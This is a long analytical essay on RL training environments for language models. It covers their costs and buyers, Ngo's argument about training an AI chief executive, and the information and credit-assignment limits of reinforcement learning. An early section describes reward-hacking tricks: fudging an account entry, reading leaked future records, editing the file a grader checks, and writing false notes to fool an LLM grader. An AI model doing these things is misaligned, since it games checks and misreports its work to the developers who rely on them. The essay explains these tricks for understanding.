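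Developers would then run the task many times, say 64, and compare the attempts. If six succeed, the average reward is 6/64, or about 0.09. Each success is 0.91 above the average and each failure 0.09 below it, so training strongly favours what the model did in the successful attempts and slightly discourages what it did in the others. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2–3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

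This procedure reinforces whatever earns the reward, including ways of getting it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grader checked only the bank balance, the model could post $995 to "miscellaneous expenses". This would correct the balance but make the profit wrong, and the customer's account would still show two payments. Checking the profit too would catch this particular trick.

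Other tricks depend on what the developers left in the container. If they copied a real company's records and forgot to remove April, the opening balances for April would reveal the answer for March. Barber and Denain report the same flaw in programming environments, where a model can look up a later version of the code that contains the fix. If the grader reads the correct balance from a bank statement, a model with permission to edit that statement can change it. The model could also write a confident note about checks it never made, and the language model that grades the note might accept it.

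Even a model that solves the tasks honestly may not become much better at closing accounts. If every practice company has the same four kinds of error, the model can do very well by learning to look for those four. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in an environment and took many rounds of revision. Varying the practice companies adds more work, and variety matters more if the developers hope the model will handle companies unlike the ones it practised on.

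### Prices and buyers

Programmers build the software for these environments, while accountants, doctors, lawyers and other professionals write the tasks, solutions and marking criteria. Barber and Denain collected the following prices, some from interviews and some from published reports:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program | About $300,000 |
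| One task | $200–2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Programming tasks can be much cheaper, because developers can extract them from existing projects. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed changes to published code. It kept those with suitable tests and checked that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. The pipeline produced 21,336 usable tasks, just under 5% of the initial pool. There is no comparable public archive of month-end accounts with tests, so an accountant has to write the tasks.

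Computing adds to the cost of each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this cost from the price of xAI's model Grok 4, which was $15 per million tokens, or word-sized pieces of text. With 64 attempts at 500,000 tokens each, one training run costs $480 per task, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a badly made task is therefore a false economy. Barber and Denain quote the $2,400 as a current cost, but it depends on the 500,000 tokens, which were a forecast for a year ahead. At the 100,000 tokens that Erdil and colleagues considered typical in August 2025, five runs would cost $480. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, so they have an interest in persuading AI companies to pay more for them.

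Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the main buyers of environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and report that it has bought copies of hundreds of websites. Google DeepMind's research teams each buy their own environments, and Google already owns Sheets, Docs and Gmail, which other companies have to imitate. Most sellers are very new companies with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

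The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 tasks, or 500 for each of 1,000 occupations. This may be too few. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 24,667 programming tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. At the same price, that many tasks for each of 1,000 occupations would cost about $49 billion, before any spending on software or computing. This is still far less than total American pay, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put at about $18 trillion a year in the statement that launched Mechanize. If a set of practice tasks were enough to automate an occupation, the task-based approach would be affordable even without Drexler's automated developers.

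### Coverage or breadth

Mechanize has given two reasons for building environments, and they lead to different predictions. The first appears in its April 2025 launch statement, in which the founders proposed to simulate "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long projects, interruptions and coordination with colleagues, so that AI could learn each kind of work by practising it. This is the task-based approach, under which an accounting environment is valuable because companies need accounts.

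Two months later, the same three founders argued for broader training in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare reinforcement learning (RL) with language modelling before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model separately for each task. They think current RL has a similar fault, because the abilities it produces quickly get worse in situations unlike those in training. They propose training on thousands of varied environments, in the hope that a model will learn to adapt to new tasks from a few examples. On this view, the accounting environment could be valuable even if nobody used the model for accounting.

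They estimate how much practice this might take from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. If each problem takes a person five minutes, that is about six years of continuous work. Raising the computing for RL to the level of pretraining means multiplying it by about 1,000, which gives 6,000 years. They round this to roughly 10,000 because nobody knows how often future developers will reuse each task. They note that this is comparable to the human labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

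GPT-3 was trained on text that people had already written for other purposes. Barnett and colleagues want to get RL tasks in a similar way, by having models recreate existing software from a detailed specification. The grader only has to check whether the copy behaves like the original. They suggest an obscure file encryption program as one starting point. Few employers need another copy of it, so the task would mainly serve to teach a model to read instructions carefully, recover from mistakes and keep going. They doubt that this would be enough to automate all work, since a skilled AI programmer might still be bad at high-level management, for example.

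Developers can tell coverage from breadth by leaving a job out of training and measuring how much practice the model needs to learn it, as with the bookkeeping model that moved to tax returns. If the accounting environment improves only accounting, developers still have to build environments for the rest of the economy. Each environment makes the next less necessary if it also helps with other jobs. Prices don't show which is happening, because a buyer would pay for good accounting tasks in either case. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to make but didn't transfer as well to other abilities. This suggests that buyers care about breadth, though it is only one seller's impression.

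### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI (and is not the Dylan Patel who wrote with Kourabi), thinks the trade in environments is evidence that AGI is some way off. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them Excel beforehand, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. Human workers don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Mechanize lists Patel among its investors, so he can't easily be accused of hostility to the business.

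Patel's best example is a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at microscope slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a system for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the system would need to learn how macrophages look on slides prepared in that laboratory, and somebody would have to build another training process for the biologist's next small task. Much of a human worker's value comes from not needing a custom training process for each task.

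A good reply, which Patel considers, is that AI companies can train a skill once and share it with every copy of a model. Suppose that teaching a model Excel costs $5 million, and that each of a million copies could instead learn it on the job for $50 in computing and supervision. Learning on the job would cost $50 million in total, so teaching Excel in advance would make sense even if the model were an excellent learner. The existence of Excel environments is therefore weak evidence that models can't learn Excel for themselves.

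Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of a typical job depends on knowledge of one company and its circumstances. The cost of training supports his view. If a training process for the biologist's slides costs $50,000 and only one laboratory can use the result, that laboratory must pay the full amount, and teaching a technician for an afternoon may be cheaper. His objection is strongest for the parts of a job that differ between employers or from week to week, and weak for the parts that are the same everywhere.

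Some people expect AI to automate AI research first, after which automated researchers would discover how to make models learn like humans. Patel replies that a company that believed this would have no reason to teach its models to make a consultant's slides. That inference seems too quick, because the ability to make slides brings in customers now, and a company might want their money whatever it expects from automated research. He is more convincing when he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn would easily discover the algorithm for it, since human researchers have been looking for decades.

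The dilemma also leaves out a middle possibility. A model that has practised on slides from hundreds of laboratories might need only twenty labelled examples from a new one, which would fit in a prompt. Practising in advance would then produce a fast learner. Patel's objection doesn't refute this breadth argument, but it does mean that supporters have to show that more environments reduce the practice a model needs in an unfamiliar workplace.

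### Driving, mathematics, law and medicine

In 2020 Ngo expected task-based training to achieve a lot in driving, medicine, law and mathematics. His forecast has held up well for driving. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, days after Ngo published his report. Developers of self-driving cars train their software on recorded and simulated driving, and combine the experience of whole fleets. In 2019 Drexler described such systems as learning from millions of miles a day. A human learner needs a tiny fraction of that because she can reuse what she learned in childhood. But driving is common enough to justify the extra practice, and a company can use the same trained software in every car.

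Mathematics also fits the forecast, with a qualification. It was among the first subjects for RL on language models because a program can easily check a numerical answer. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and conclude that further training produced 18 months of improvement. They also say that large amounts of mathematical and programming data helped the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is large-scale task-specific training. But pretraining had already taught these models to read a problem and write an argument, and the Olympiad problems were new, so the model still had to generalise within mathematics.

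In law, by contrast, the generalisation-based approach succeeded first. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify, without being trained specifically for it. The pretraining text must still have included a great deal of legal writing, and perhaps a lot of exam preparation. Passing the exam turned out to be a poor indicator of whether a model could do a lawyer's job. Reed wrote in May 2026 that it was surprising that an AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near practising law.

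Companies are now trying to fill that gap with task-specific training. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the head of Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write training tasks, presents a legal environment that Mercor built with lawyers from leading firms. Mercor claims that it produces a large improvement on specialised tasks with a modest amount of computing. This is a seller's claim, but if it is accurate, it partly supports generalisation, because a model that needs only modest extra training to do legal work must have already learned most of what it needed elsewhere.

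Medicine has fit Ngo's forecast least well, even though it offers plenty of data. Many people predicted that image-recognition systems, which developers train on labelled scans, would automate radiology. Kourabi and Patel observed in January 2026 that this had not happened, even though the systems had kept improving, because radiology involves more than reading scans. Language models followed the generalisation-based approach and learned to answer medical questions largely from general text, and developers are now adding training environments built around patients' electronic records. Task-based training has produced systems that read scans well, but it has had less success with the rest of the radiologist's job. The biologist with her slides has a similar problem, since her next task may be one that nobody has prepared for training.

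## The argument that an AI chief executive must generalise

Ngo used the job of chief executive as his main example of work that developers would struggle to train an AI for directly. Slightly filled out, his argument has five premises:

1. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire, gives speeches and so on, and doing any of these well depends on the whole situation of the company and the world around it.
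2. That situation is too broad to simulate well enough for an AI to practise in it, as game-playing AIs practise in their games.
3. Real chief executives are too few, and their results take too long to appear, to supply the data for learning by trial and error.
4. People nevertheless become good chief executives with little practice at the job itself, by reusing skills they learned elsewhere.
5. Developers will build AIs that can reuse skills in this way before they are able to overcome the shortage of data by sheer effort.

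He concluded that the first AI to run a company well will probably be one that generalises. This forecasts which approach will succeed first, so it does not rule out direct training also working eventually.

### Splitting the job into tasks

A company's situation, as Ngo used the term, includes its industry, size, location and culture, its relations with competitors and governments, and how all of these will change over the coming decades. Suppose a company that makes bicycle brakes needs a new head of sales. The right candidate depends on whether the company will keep selling to bicycle manufacturers or start selling to the public. That depends on whether its largest customer is about to make its own brakes, which may depend on tariffs. An AI that had practised only judging candidates' CVs would miss most of this.

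One objection is that a chief executive's job may look indivisible only because nobody has yet divided it into tasks. Developers could train one system to draft speeches, another to assess candidates and a third to forecast demand, as Drexler proposed for services in general. Whether this would work depends partly on how chief executives spend their time.

*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence. Earlier researchers followed executives in person, which limited them to small samples. Henry Mintzberg's well-known 1973 study covered five people for a week. Bandiera's team instead telephoned 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing companies in six countries, or their assistants, every day for a week. They logged each activity that lasted longer than 15 minutes, recording its type, its length, whether it was planned, how many people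 took part, and which departments or outside groups those people came from.

The executives worked about 50 hours a week and spent 70% of their time interacting with other people, mostly their own employees. They spent the rest on supporting activities, such as preparing for meetings and travelling between them. In some respects this looks like a job that developers could split up. The executives spent only 4% of their time on emergencies and cancelled just under 10% of what they had planned. The researchers counted 4,253 distinct kinds of activity, but the 654 most widely shared kinds accounted for 78% of the time spent with others.

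These kinds reveal little about what anyone was trying to achieve. A planned one-hour meeting with the heads of finance and marketing counts as the same activity whether they discuss a price rise or the closure of a factory. A developer who wanted to build an RL environment for such a meeting would still have to decide what a good outcome is, which varies by company.

The study also found that the same way of working suits some companies better than others. A machine-learning algorithm placed the diaries on a scale between two patterns, which the researchers called "managers" and "leaders". Managers spent more time on factory visits and one-to-one meetings with production staff and suppliers. Leaders spent more time with other senior executives and in larger meetings that brought several departments together. A one-standard-deviation move towards the leader end was associated with 7% higher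 sales, after adjusting for factors such as the number of employees and capital. But the researchers' model of how companies and executives find each other fitted the data best if some companies do better with managers, and it implied that 17% of companies had the wrong type of chief executive. *Is your CEO right for the job?* (Hansen, 2020), a plain-language account by one of the researchers, gives two examples. A multinational taking its product into a new market needs a leader, whereas a company setting up a factory may be better off with a manager who knows the production process.

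Boards seem to agree that the job differs from company to company. *The demand for executive skills* (Fuller, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 17 years of confidential job descriptions from one of the world's largest headhunting firms. Each description sets out what the new executive should achieve and the skills needed, and a committee of the board largely determines its content. The researchers grouped the skills into six clusters, ranging from administration and finance to persuading and listening. On average, companies asked for a wider range of skills from chief executives than from specialists such as finance chiefs, and the mix varied considerably between companies. Demand for social skills grew over the period and was higher at larger companies.

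Splitting the job into tasks helps with some of it, but somebody still has to combine the pieces. A system trained to draft speeches can do so once it knows what the speech is for, and one trained to assess candidates can do so once it knows what the company will be selling in three years. The chief executive supplies those answers and has to keep them consistent with one another. Ngo made much the same objection to Drexler's services, whose coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world. The premise therefore looks right about the most important part of the job, although an AI that only had to do that part would have less to learn than Ngo's list of tasks suggests.

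### Simulating a company

Ngo's claim that developers could hardly simulate the context of a chief executive's job is less convincing now than when he made it. In 2020, simulating a company would have meant writing rules for the behaviour of every employee, customer and competitor. Now one language model can play a customer who is angry about a late delivery and another can play a manager who hides bad news, without anyone writing rules for either. Researchers already test models by giving them small simulated businesses to run.

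But an AI that practises in a simulation will learn whatever works there, and what it learns is useful only if real companies respond the same way. Game-playing systems don't have this problem. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and score finished games. Nobody has equivalent rules for how a brake manufacturer and its customers behave.

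Errors also build up over time. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts how a company's fortunes will change in 95% of quarters, which would be remarkably accurate. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets twelve quarters in a row right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. Those twelve quarters matter because Bandiera and colleagues found that a new chief executive takes about three years to make a difference. Trial-and-error training makes the problem worse because it rewards the AI for exploiting the simulator's errors. If simulated customers stay after price rises that would drive real customers away, the AI will learn to keep raising prices.

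A supporter of simulation could reply that practice doesn't have to be fully realistic. Pilots learn a lot in flight simulators that contain no passengers. An AI might similarly learn to handle a budget crisis or a difficult negotiation in a rough simulation, then cope with a real company that differs from it in many ways. This seems plausible, but it would be the generalisation-based approach, because the AI would be relying on skills from one setting to do well in another.

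Someone who could build an accurate simulation of a company might still not know how to run it, just as a person can know the rules of chess perfectly and still play badly. The simulator would only have to predict how people and markets respond to a strategy, and the AI could then search for a good strategy by itself. However, the simulator would have to predict responses to strategies that nobody has tried, at companies that don't yet exist in that form. A language model that could do this would have generalised a long way from its training text. The second premise could therefore be false without weakening Ngo's conclusion much, because the simulator would do most of the generalising instead of the chief executive.

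### How much data chief executives supply

If developers can't simulate the job, they could try to learn from people who have done it. A rough calculation shows how little experience there is by the standards of game-playing AI. Take 500 large companies over 50 years, and assume that each chief executive stays for ten years, which is the average in Bandiera's sample. This gives

500 × 50 / 10 = 2,500 tenures.

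AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. That is 17,600 games of chess, or 8,400 of Go, for each of 2,500 chief executive tenures. If 500 companies each appoint a new chief executive every ten years, they produce 50 tenures a year, and would take about 420,000 years to produce as many tenures as AlphaZero played games of Go.

The assumptions are easy to dispute. The ten-year average comes from people who were still in the job, and the heads of family firms, who stay much longer than professional executives, pull it up. The number of companies is a matter of choice. Other assumptions give these results:

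| Companies | Average tenure | Tenures in 50 years | AlphaZero chess games per tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 years | 2,500 | 17,600 |
| 500 | 5 years | 5,000 | 8,800 |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 50,000 | 880 |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 100,000 | 440 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 years | 5,000,000 | 9 |

Halving the tenure makes little difference, but adding smaller companies can remove most of the gap, because they far outnumber large ones. Even in Bandiera's sample, the median company had only 300 employees. An AI that learned from a million small firms and then ran a multinational would still have to apply its skills to a rather different job, so the last row of the table describes a mixture of the two approaches.

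Counting whole tenures may also understate how much each one contains. Like a game, a tenure has a final result but consists of many smaller steps. Bandiera's team recorded about 38 activities per executive in a week. Over ten years of 48 working weeks, that is roughly 18,000 activities, so 2,500 tenures would contain about 45 million. AlphaZero's training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. Measured in steps, the ratio between the two falls from 17,600 to about 60.

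This comparison is too favourable to the chief executives, because nobody has recorded those 45 million activities or knows how good most of them were. AlphaZero could identify promising moves at each position by searching ahead, but the search depended on knowing the rules. An executive who spends an hour persuading a supplier to lower its prices gets no comparable guidance about whether another use of that hour would have been better.

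The results of a tenure are also slow and noisy. AlphaZero played about 1,360 games of chess a second, and the rules determined whether each was a win, a draw or a loss. A company may have to wait three years to see the effect of a new chief executive, and by then a recession or a competitor's bankruptcy may have mattered more. Suppose that one style of management produces 7% higher sales than another, and that luck makes sales vary between otherwise similar companies with a standard deviation of 30%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a researcher would need about 290 tenures of each style to tell them apart. Answering this one question would therefore take nearly a quarter of the 2,500 tenures. The same tenures could help to answer other questions too, but there would be far too few to learn which style suits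 which kind of company.

AlphaZero started from random parameters, so a language model that has already read about companies should need far fewer attempts than AlphaZero did. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks for its V3.2 model, which is only about ten times the 2,500 tenures. But a model can attempt a programming task dozens of times from the same starting point, and developers can compare the attempts, whereas a company cannot rerun the same years with a different chief executive. If the model needs fewer attempts because of what it learned in pretraining, then generalisation is making up for the missing data.

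### Filings, memoirs and case studies

A large language model can learn from listed companies' annual reports, former chief executives' memoirs and business school case studies without any trial and error. Fuller and colleagues trained a language-processing model on every *Harvard Business Review* article since 1922 to teach it how words relate to one another in business. Counting tenures as if they were games leaves out this written data. Such data barely mattered for AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

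This is a good objection to the third premise as Ngo stated it, because he compared the number of chief executives with the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. A model trained on ten thousand accounts of failed mergers may learn a great deal about mergers. But it would be as hard as GPT-3 to classify as task-based or generalisation-based, because training on accounts of chief executives at work is arguably training on the task itself.

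How much can be learned from the accounts depends on what they leave out. To learn from a decision, one ideally needs to know what the executive knew at the time, which options she rejected, what she did, and what resulted. An annual report gives the results and an official explanation for them. A memoir gives one person's recollection, often written after the outcome was known, and successful executives are more likely to find a publisher. Neither is likely to include private conversations, such as one in which the head of production admitted that a new factory would open late.

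Much of the missing material is private. The job descriptions that Fuller and colleagues studied normally go only to candidates. When Bandiera's team asked 6,527 companies to join its study, 17% agreed, which the team considered high for a survey of this kind. The participating executives provided a week of diary entries, which didn't record what anybody said. Emails and recordings of meetings would be much more useful for training, but companies have obvious reasons to keep them from outsiders.

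So an AI that learns from the written record will probably become a well-informed adviser sooner than it becomes a competent executive. It might learn from case studies that mergers often fail when the two companies have different cultures. It would still have to recognise from a few evasive emails that this is happening at its own company, and decide what to do.

### Pooling the experience of many companies

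A human chief executive learns from one company at a time, but a single AI model could run thousands at once. Developers could train it on the combined results, much as they pool the experience of self-driving cars. If 20,000 companies used the same model, it would have 20,000 results to learn from after three years, eight times the estimate of 2,500 tenures. The data would also be better, because the system could log all the information it had and every action it took, and its developers could have it vary some decisions at random to find out what works.

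Many company decisions also produce results in much less than three years. A price change affects sales within weeks, and it is usually clear within a year whether a new employee was a good choice. Pooling could give a model a great deal of practice at these parts of the job. Pooling helps least with decisions such as whether to enter a new industry, which a company makes rarely and in circumstances that few others share.

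In practice, rival companies would also be reluctant to let a shared model learn from their secrets. The more companies used the model, the more it would change the markets it had learned from. If three airlines all took its advice to open the same route, for example, the advice could be bad because all three had followed it, and past results from a single airline would not have revealed this.

The main difficulty is that an AI would have to be fairly good at the job before it could collect the data to learn it. Twenty thousand boards will not hand over their companies to an AI that would ruin some of them while learning. A possible solution is to start with an AI that advises chief executives. RogerDearnaley (2025), in the discussion of *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, suspected that developers would train such an assistant first and then use it to gather the data for an automated chief executive.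 The alternative he gave was a system capable enough to generalise to the job from easier tasks.

The adviser is a plausible product that companies would have a reason to pay for from the beginning. It would see documents that never reach the public and learn which of its suggestions the executive rejected. But if the executive always makes the final decision, the results partly reflect her judgement, and the adviser gets little practice at acting on its own. Before anyone let it watch, it would also need to be useful at companies it had never seen. Pooling therefore seems a good way to turn an AI that already has some general business ability into an excellent chief executive, but a poor way to produce that ability.

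### How people learn the job

People can run companies without practising on thousands of them. If they couldn't, Ngo would have shown that the job is hard to train for, but given no reason to think a general system could do it.

The executives in Bandiera's study were 51 years old on average and had been in the job for ten years, so a typical one took over at about 41. Nearly all had a university degree, and about half had an MBA. One might object that their earlier careers were a long training for the job. A finance chief who attends board meetings for five years is already practising part of a chief executive's job, and companies pay for that experience. Fuller and colleagues cite research on the growing importance of "generalist" executives, who have worked in several industries before their appointment.

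But a chief executive still gets far less practice than a game-playing AI needs. Somebody who had kept up a chief executive's schedule for 20 years before her appointment would have taken part in about 36,000 activities, most of them in other jobs, whereas AlphaZero played 21 million complete games of Go. Those 20 years are also the kind of preparation Ngo had in mind, because experience in other jobs helps only if the skills carry over.

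A better objection is that the job may be more familiar to humans than it seems. If chief executives spend 70% of their time dealing with other people, much of their work consists of persuading, judging whom to trust and holding a group together. Evolution may already have trained people for this part, so they only have to generalise to the rest, such as finance and strategy. An AI whose training lacked anything similar would have to generalise further. Language models do learn from an enormous amount of human conversation and argument, which may be a reasonable substitute, although reading about office politics is different from taking part in it.

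Humans are also far from reliable at the job. An estimated 17% of companies have the wrong type of chief executive, even though boards spend between three months and a year searching for the right person. This suggests that skills which work well at one company may work badly at another. So the fourth premise is true in a modest sense, since some carefully selected people do the job well enough after working elsewhere. This suffices for Ngo's purpose, because it shows that people can overcome the shortage of practice.

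### Why Ngo expected general systems first

Ngo conceded that developers might eventually build an AI that outperforms human chief executives by training it directly on their tasks. He thought this could take an enormous research and engineering effort, with help from other task-based AIs. The effort might combine the detailed simulations, private company records, and model trained on thousands of businesses at once that are described above.

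He expected general systems to arrive well before that effort became feasible, because developers can train them on tasks where data is plentiful. His example was an agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world. Even if the simulation is very different from reality, the agent could become good at planning and learning, and then adapt quickly to real tasks.

The economics also favour general systems. The few thousand large companies that need a chief executive are a small market, but a general system could earn back its cost in much more common jobs, such as accounting and programming, before it ran a company.

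However, this last premise depends on a prediction about AI, which facts about chief executives cannot establish. If agents trained in simulated worlds learn very little that helps them elsewhere, executive data would still be scarce, but general systems would no longer be the easier route, and the herculean effort might succeed first. Or neither approach might work for a long time. So someone could consistently accept everything Ngo wrote about chief executives and still doubt his conclusion.

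The outcome may be less clear-cut than Ngo expected, since developers now combine the two approaches in the same model. An AI that runs a company will probably have learned from general text, practised on tasks from many jobs, and spent some time in simulated businesses. Ngo's forecast will have been essentially right if the AI needs to practise on a few hundred simulated companies before it can manage a real one, but wrong if it needs tens of millions, even if it is also good at other things.

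### Founders, policymakers and scientists

Ngo thought roughly the same argument applied to other very influential jobs, including those of entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who reshape their fields. The data differ between these jobs, so the argument is stronger for some than for others.

The argument applies well to founders of unusual companies. A founder with a truly new idea is attempting something that past examples don't cover, even though there have been many more founders than chief executives of large firms, and most start-ups succeed or fail sooner than a multinational does. Amazon was Jeff Bezos's first company, so he can't have learned to found it by founding others. The argument is much weaker for small online shops that resemble one another. An AI could open thousands of these cheaply, see within months which ones make money, and learn from the results.

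The argument applies to national policymakers at least as well as to chief executives. With about 195 countries and an average of four years in office, 50 years would produce roughly 2,400 heads of government, almost the same as the estimate for large companies. Their results are harder to score because people disagree about both what a government should achieve and whether it achieved it. Nobody can rerun a war or a financial crisis with a different prime minister. Some policy work, however, gives frequent, measurable feedback. For example, a city can adjust the timing of its traffic lights every week and measure the queues, and an AI can get more practice in a traffic simulator.

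In science, the argument applies to only some parts of the work. A program can check a mathematical proof within seconds, so developers can give an AI as many theorems to practise on as they can collect. They can do something similar in any field where a simulation or an automated laboratory gives quick and trustworthy results. Deciding which questions are worth asking is harder to train for, because scientists who change the direction of a field are rare and their colleagues may take decades to recognise that they were right. An AI could therefore become superhuman at proving theorems through task-specific training and still need to generalise to come up with something like the theory of evolution.

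The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary jobs, including many that require long training. Millions of people keep accounts, translate documents, drive lorries or answer customers' complaints, and it usually takes hours or days to find out whether they did it properly. The argument doesn't even apply to some managers. A retail chain with 2,000 similar shops produces 24,000 monthly results a year, and an AI could learn a lot about managing those shops from these records. It would be less well prepared to decide, as the chief executive would have to, whether to close half of them and sell online.

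## What reinforcement learning struggles with

A chief executive's job produces too few results for an AI to learn it by trial and error, but reinforcement learning (RL) also has trouble with jobs that an AI can practise as often as its developers like. Some of the problems come from the reward, and others come from what happens to a network's weights during and after training. Starting from a language model has made some of these problems much less severe than they were in 2020.

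### How much a pass or fail can teach

Suppose a bookkeeping model has to enter a payment under one of 100 account codes, and it has no idea which is right. Showing it the correct code rules out the other 99, which gives it log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. (One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) If developers only tell it whether its guess was right, it usually learns that one code in 100 is wrong, which is worth about 0.014 bits. Averaged over successes and failures, an attempt with probability p of success yields at most

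H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 1%, the first term is 0.01 × 6.64 and the second is 0.99 × 0.0145, which add up to about 0.08 bits. An attempt with an even chance of success yields 1 bit. The information falls again once success is routine, because another pass is no surprise. As in the accounting example, an algorithm that compares 64 attempts at a task also learns nothing when all of them end the same way:

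| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts all end the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 94% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 53% |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 bit | almost 0% |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 53% |

Long tasks make this worse, because the model may have to write many tokens to get its one bit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits from each token of text early in pretraining, and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL, a long chain of reasoning may take over 10,000 tokens, and a task that takes a person 90 minutes may take a million. The most a model can learn from a given amount of computing is then roughly a million times lower than in pretraining. For month-long projects, the essay quotes the prospect of "one bit of learning per month".

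*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that fits this estimate. Researchers left a language model's 8 billion weights unchanged and trained a small add-on with about 3 million values. After RL on mathematics problems, the model with the add-on did as well as one with all its weights trained. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, it could supply at most 320,000 bits, and even the add-on had plenty of room for them.

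*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that, despite this low ceiling on information, RL can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or thousands of training steps. The essay speculates that this is because the few bits RL provides all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. It also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts word for word supplies far more information but works less well. The Oxford essay concedes that some of the information in text is not very valuable, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

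Both essays predict that the gains from RL will be narrow. A small amount of well-targeted information can help a model master a skill it nearly has, but it can't teach the model a broad range of knowledge and skills. RL is therefore well suited to the task-based approach but a poor way to produce a general system from scratch.

Developers can get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit, although according to the Oxford essay this would probably add no more than a few useful bits. In another method, on-policy distillation, the model makes its own attempts and a teacher model provides a training signal for every token. *Iterative RandOpt* groups this method with RL for how it explores and with supervised learning for how it updates the weights. Because on-policy distillation needs a teacher that already performs well, it is better for passing on an existing ability than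 for creating a new one.

### Which action earned the reward

Reinforcement learning struggles to identify which actions were responsible for a result, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. For example, an agent might send 40 emails to negotiate a supply contract, and the deal might collapse three months later because the third email promised a delivery date that the factory couldn't meet. GRPO, the usual algorithm for language models, compares whole attempts, so it would make all 40 emails less likely, including the 39 good ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys efforts to solve this problem and explains why it has become more serious. A solution to a mathematics problem runs from about 500 to somewhat over 30,000 tokens, whereas an agent that uses software may take 100 turns and 500,000 tokens before it gets any reward.

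With enough attempts the unfair penalties cancel out, because good emails also turn up in successful negotiations. But longer jobs need more attempts. In a simple model, a job has n independent decisions, each of which adds or subtracts one point with equal probability, and the agent sees only the total. Changing one decision moves the total by 2 points, while the others make it vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1). By the usual statistical standards, detecting the effect takes about 3.9(n − 1) attempts for each of the two choices. That is about 35 attempts per choice for a job with 10 decisions and 390 for a job with 100. The longer attempts also contain ten times as many decisions, so the total work rises about a hundredfold. A simulator might do that work in an afternoon, but real negotiations that take three months each can't be run that fast.

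The traditional remedy is a critic, a second network that predicts the final result from the current situation. If the critic puts the chance of a deal at 60% before the third email and 20% after it, the algorithm can penalise that email immediately. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that this is hard with language models because the critic has to be very large, which takes a lot of compute, and it learns slowly when rewards are rare.

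Several methods from 2026 look back from the result instead. They compare how often the agent takes an action in successful attempts with how often it takes that action overall. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success),

where every probability refers to the same situation. For the third email the ratio is 20% / 60%, or one third, so the email is only a third as common in successful negotiations as in negotiations generally. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced this approach for language-model agents, and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes how it uses the language model itself to judge each step afterwards. *GraphHCA* avoids that extra pass by working from the right-hand side of the equation, which needs only one number for each situation. In *Self-Credit* (2026),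 the agent summarises its work as it goes and cites the turns that mattered most. The algorithm then compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts, and gives more weight to the turns that distinguish them. This beat the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks.

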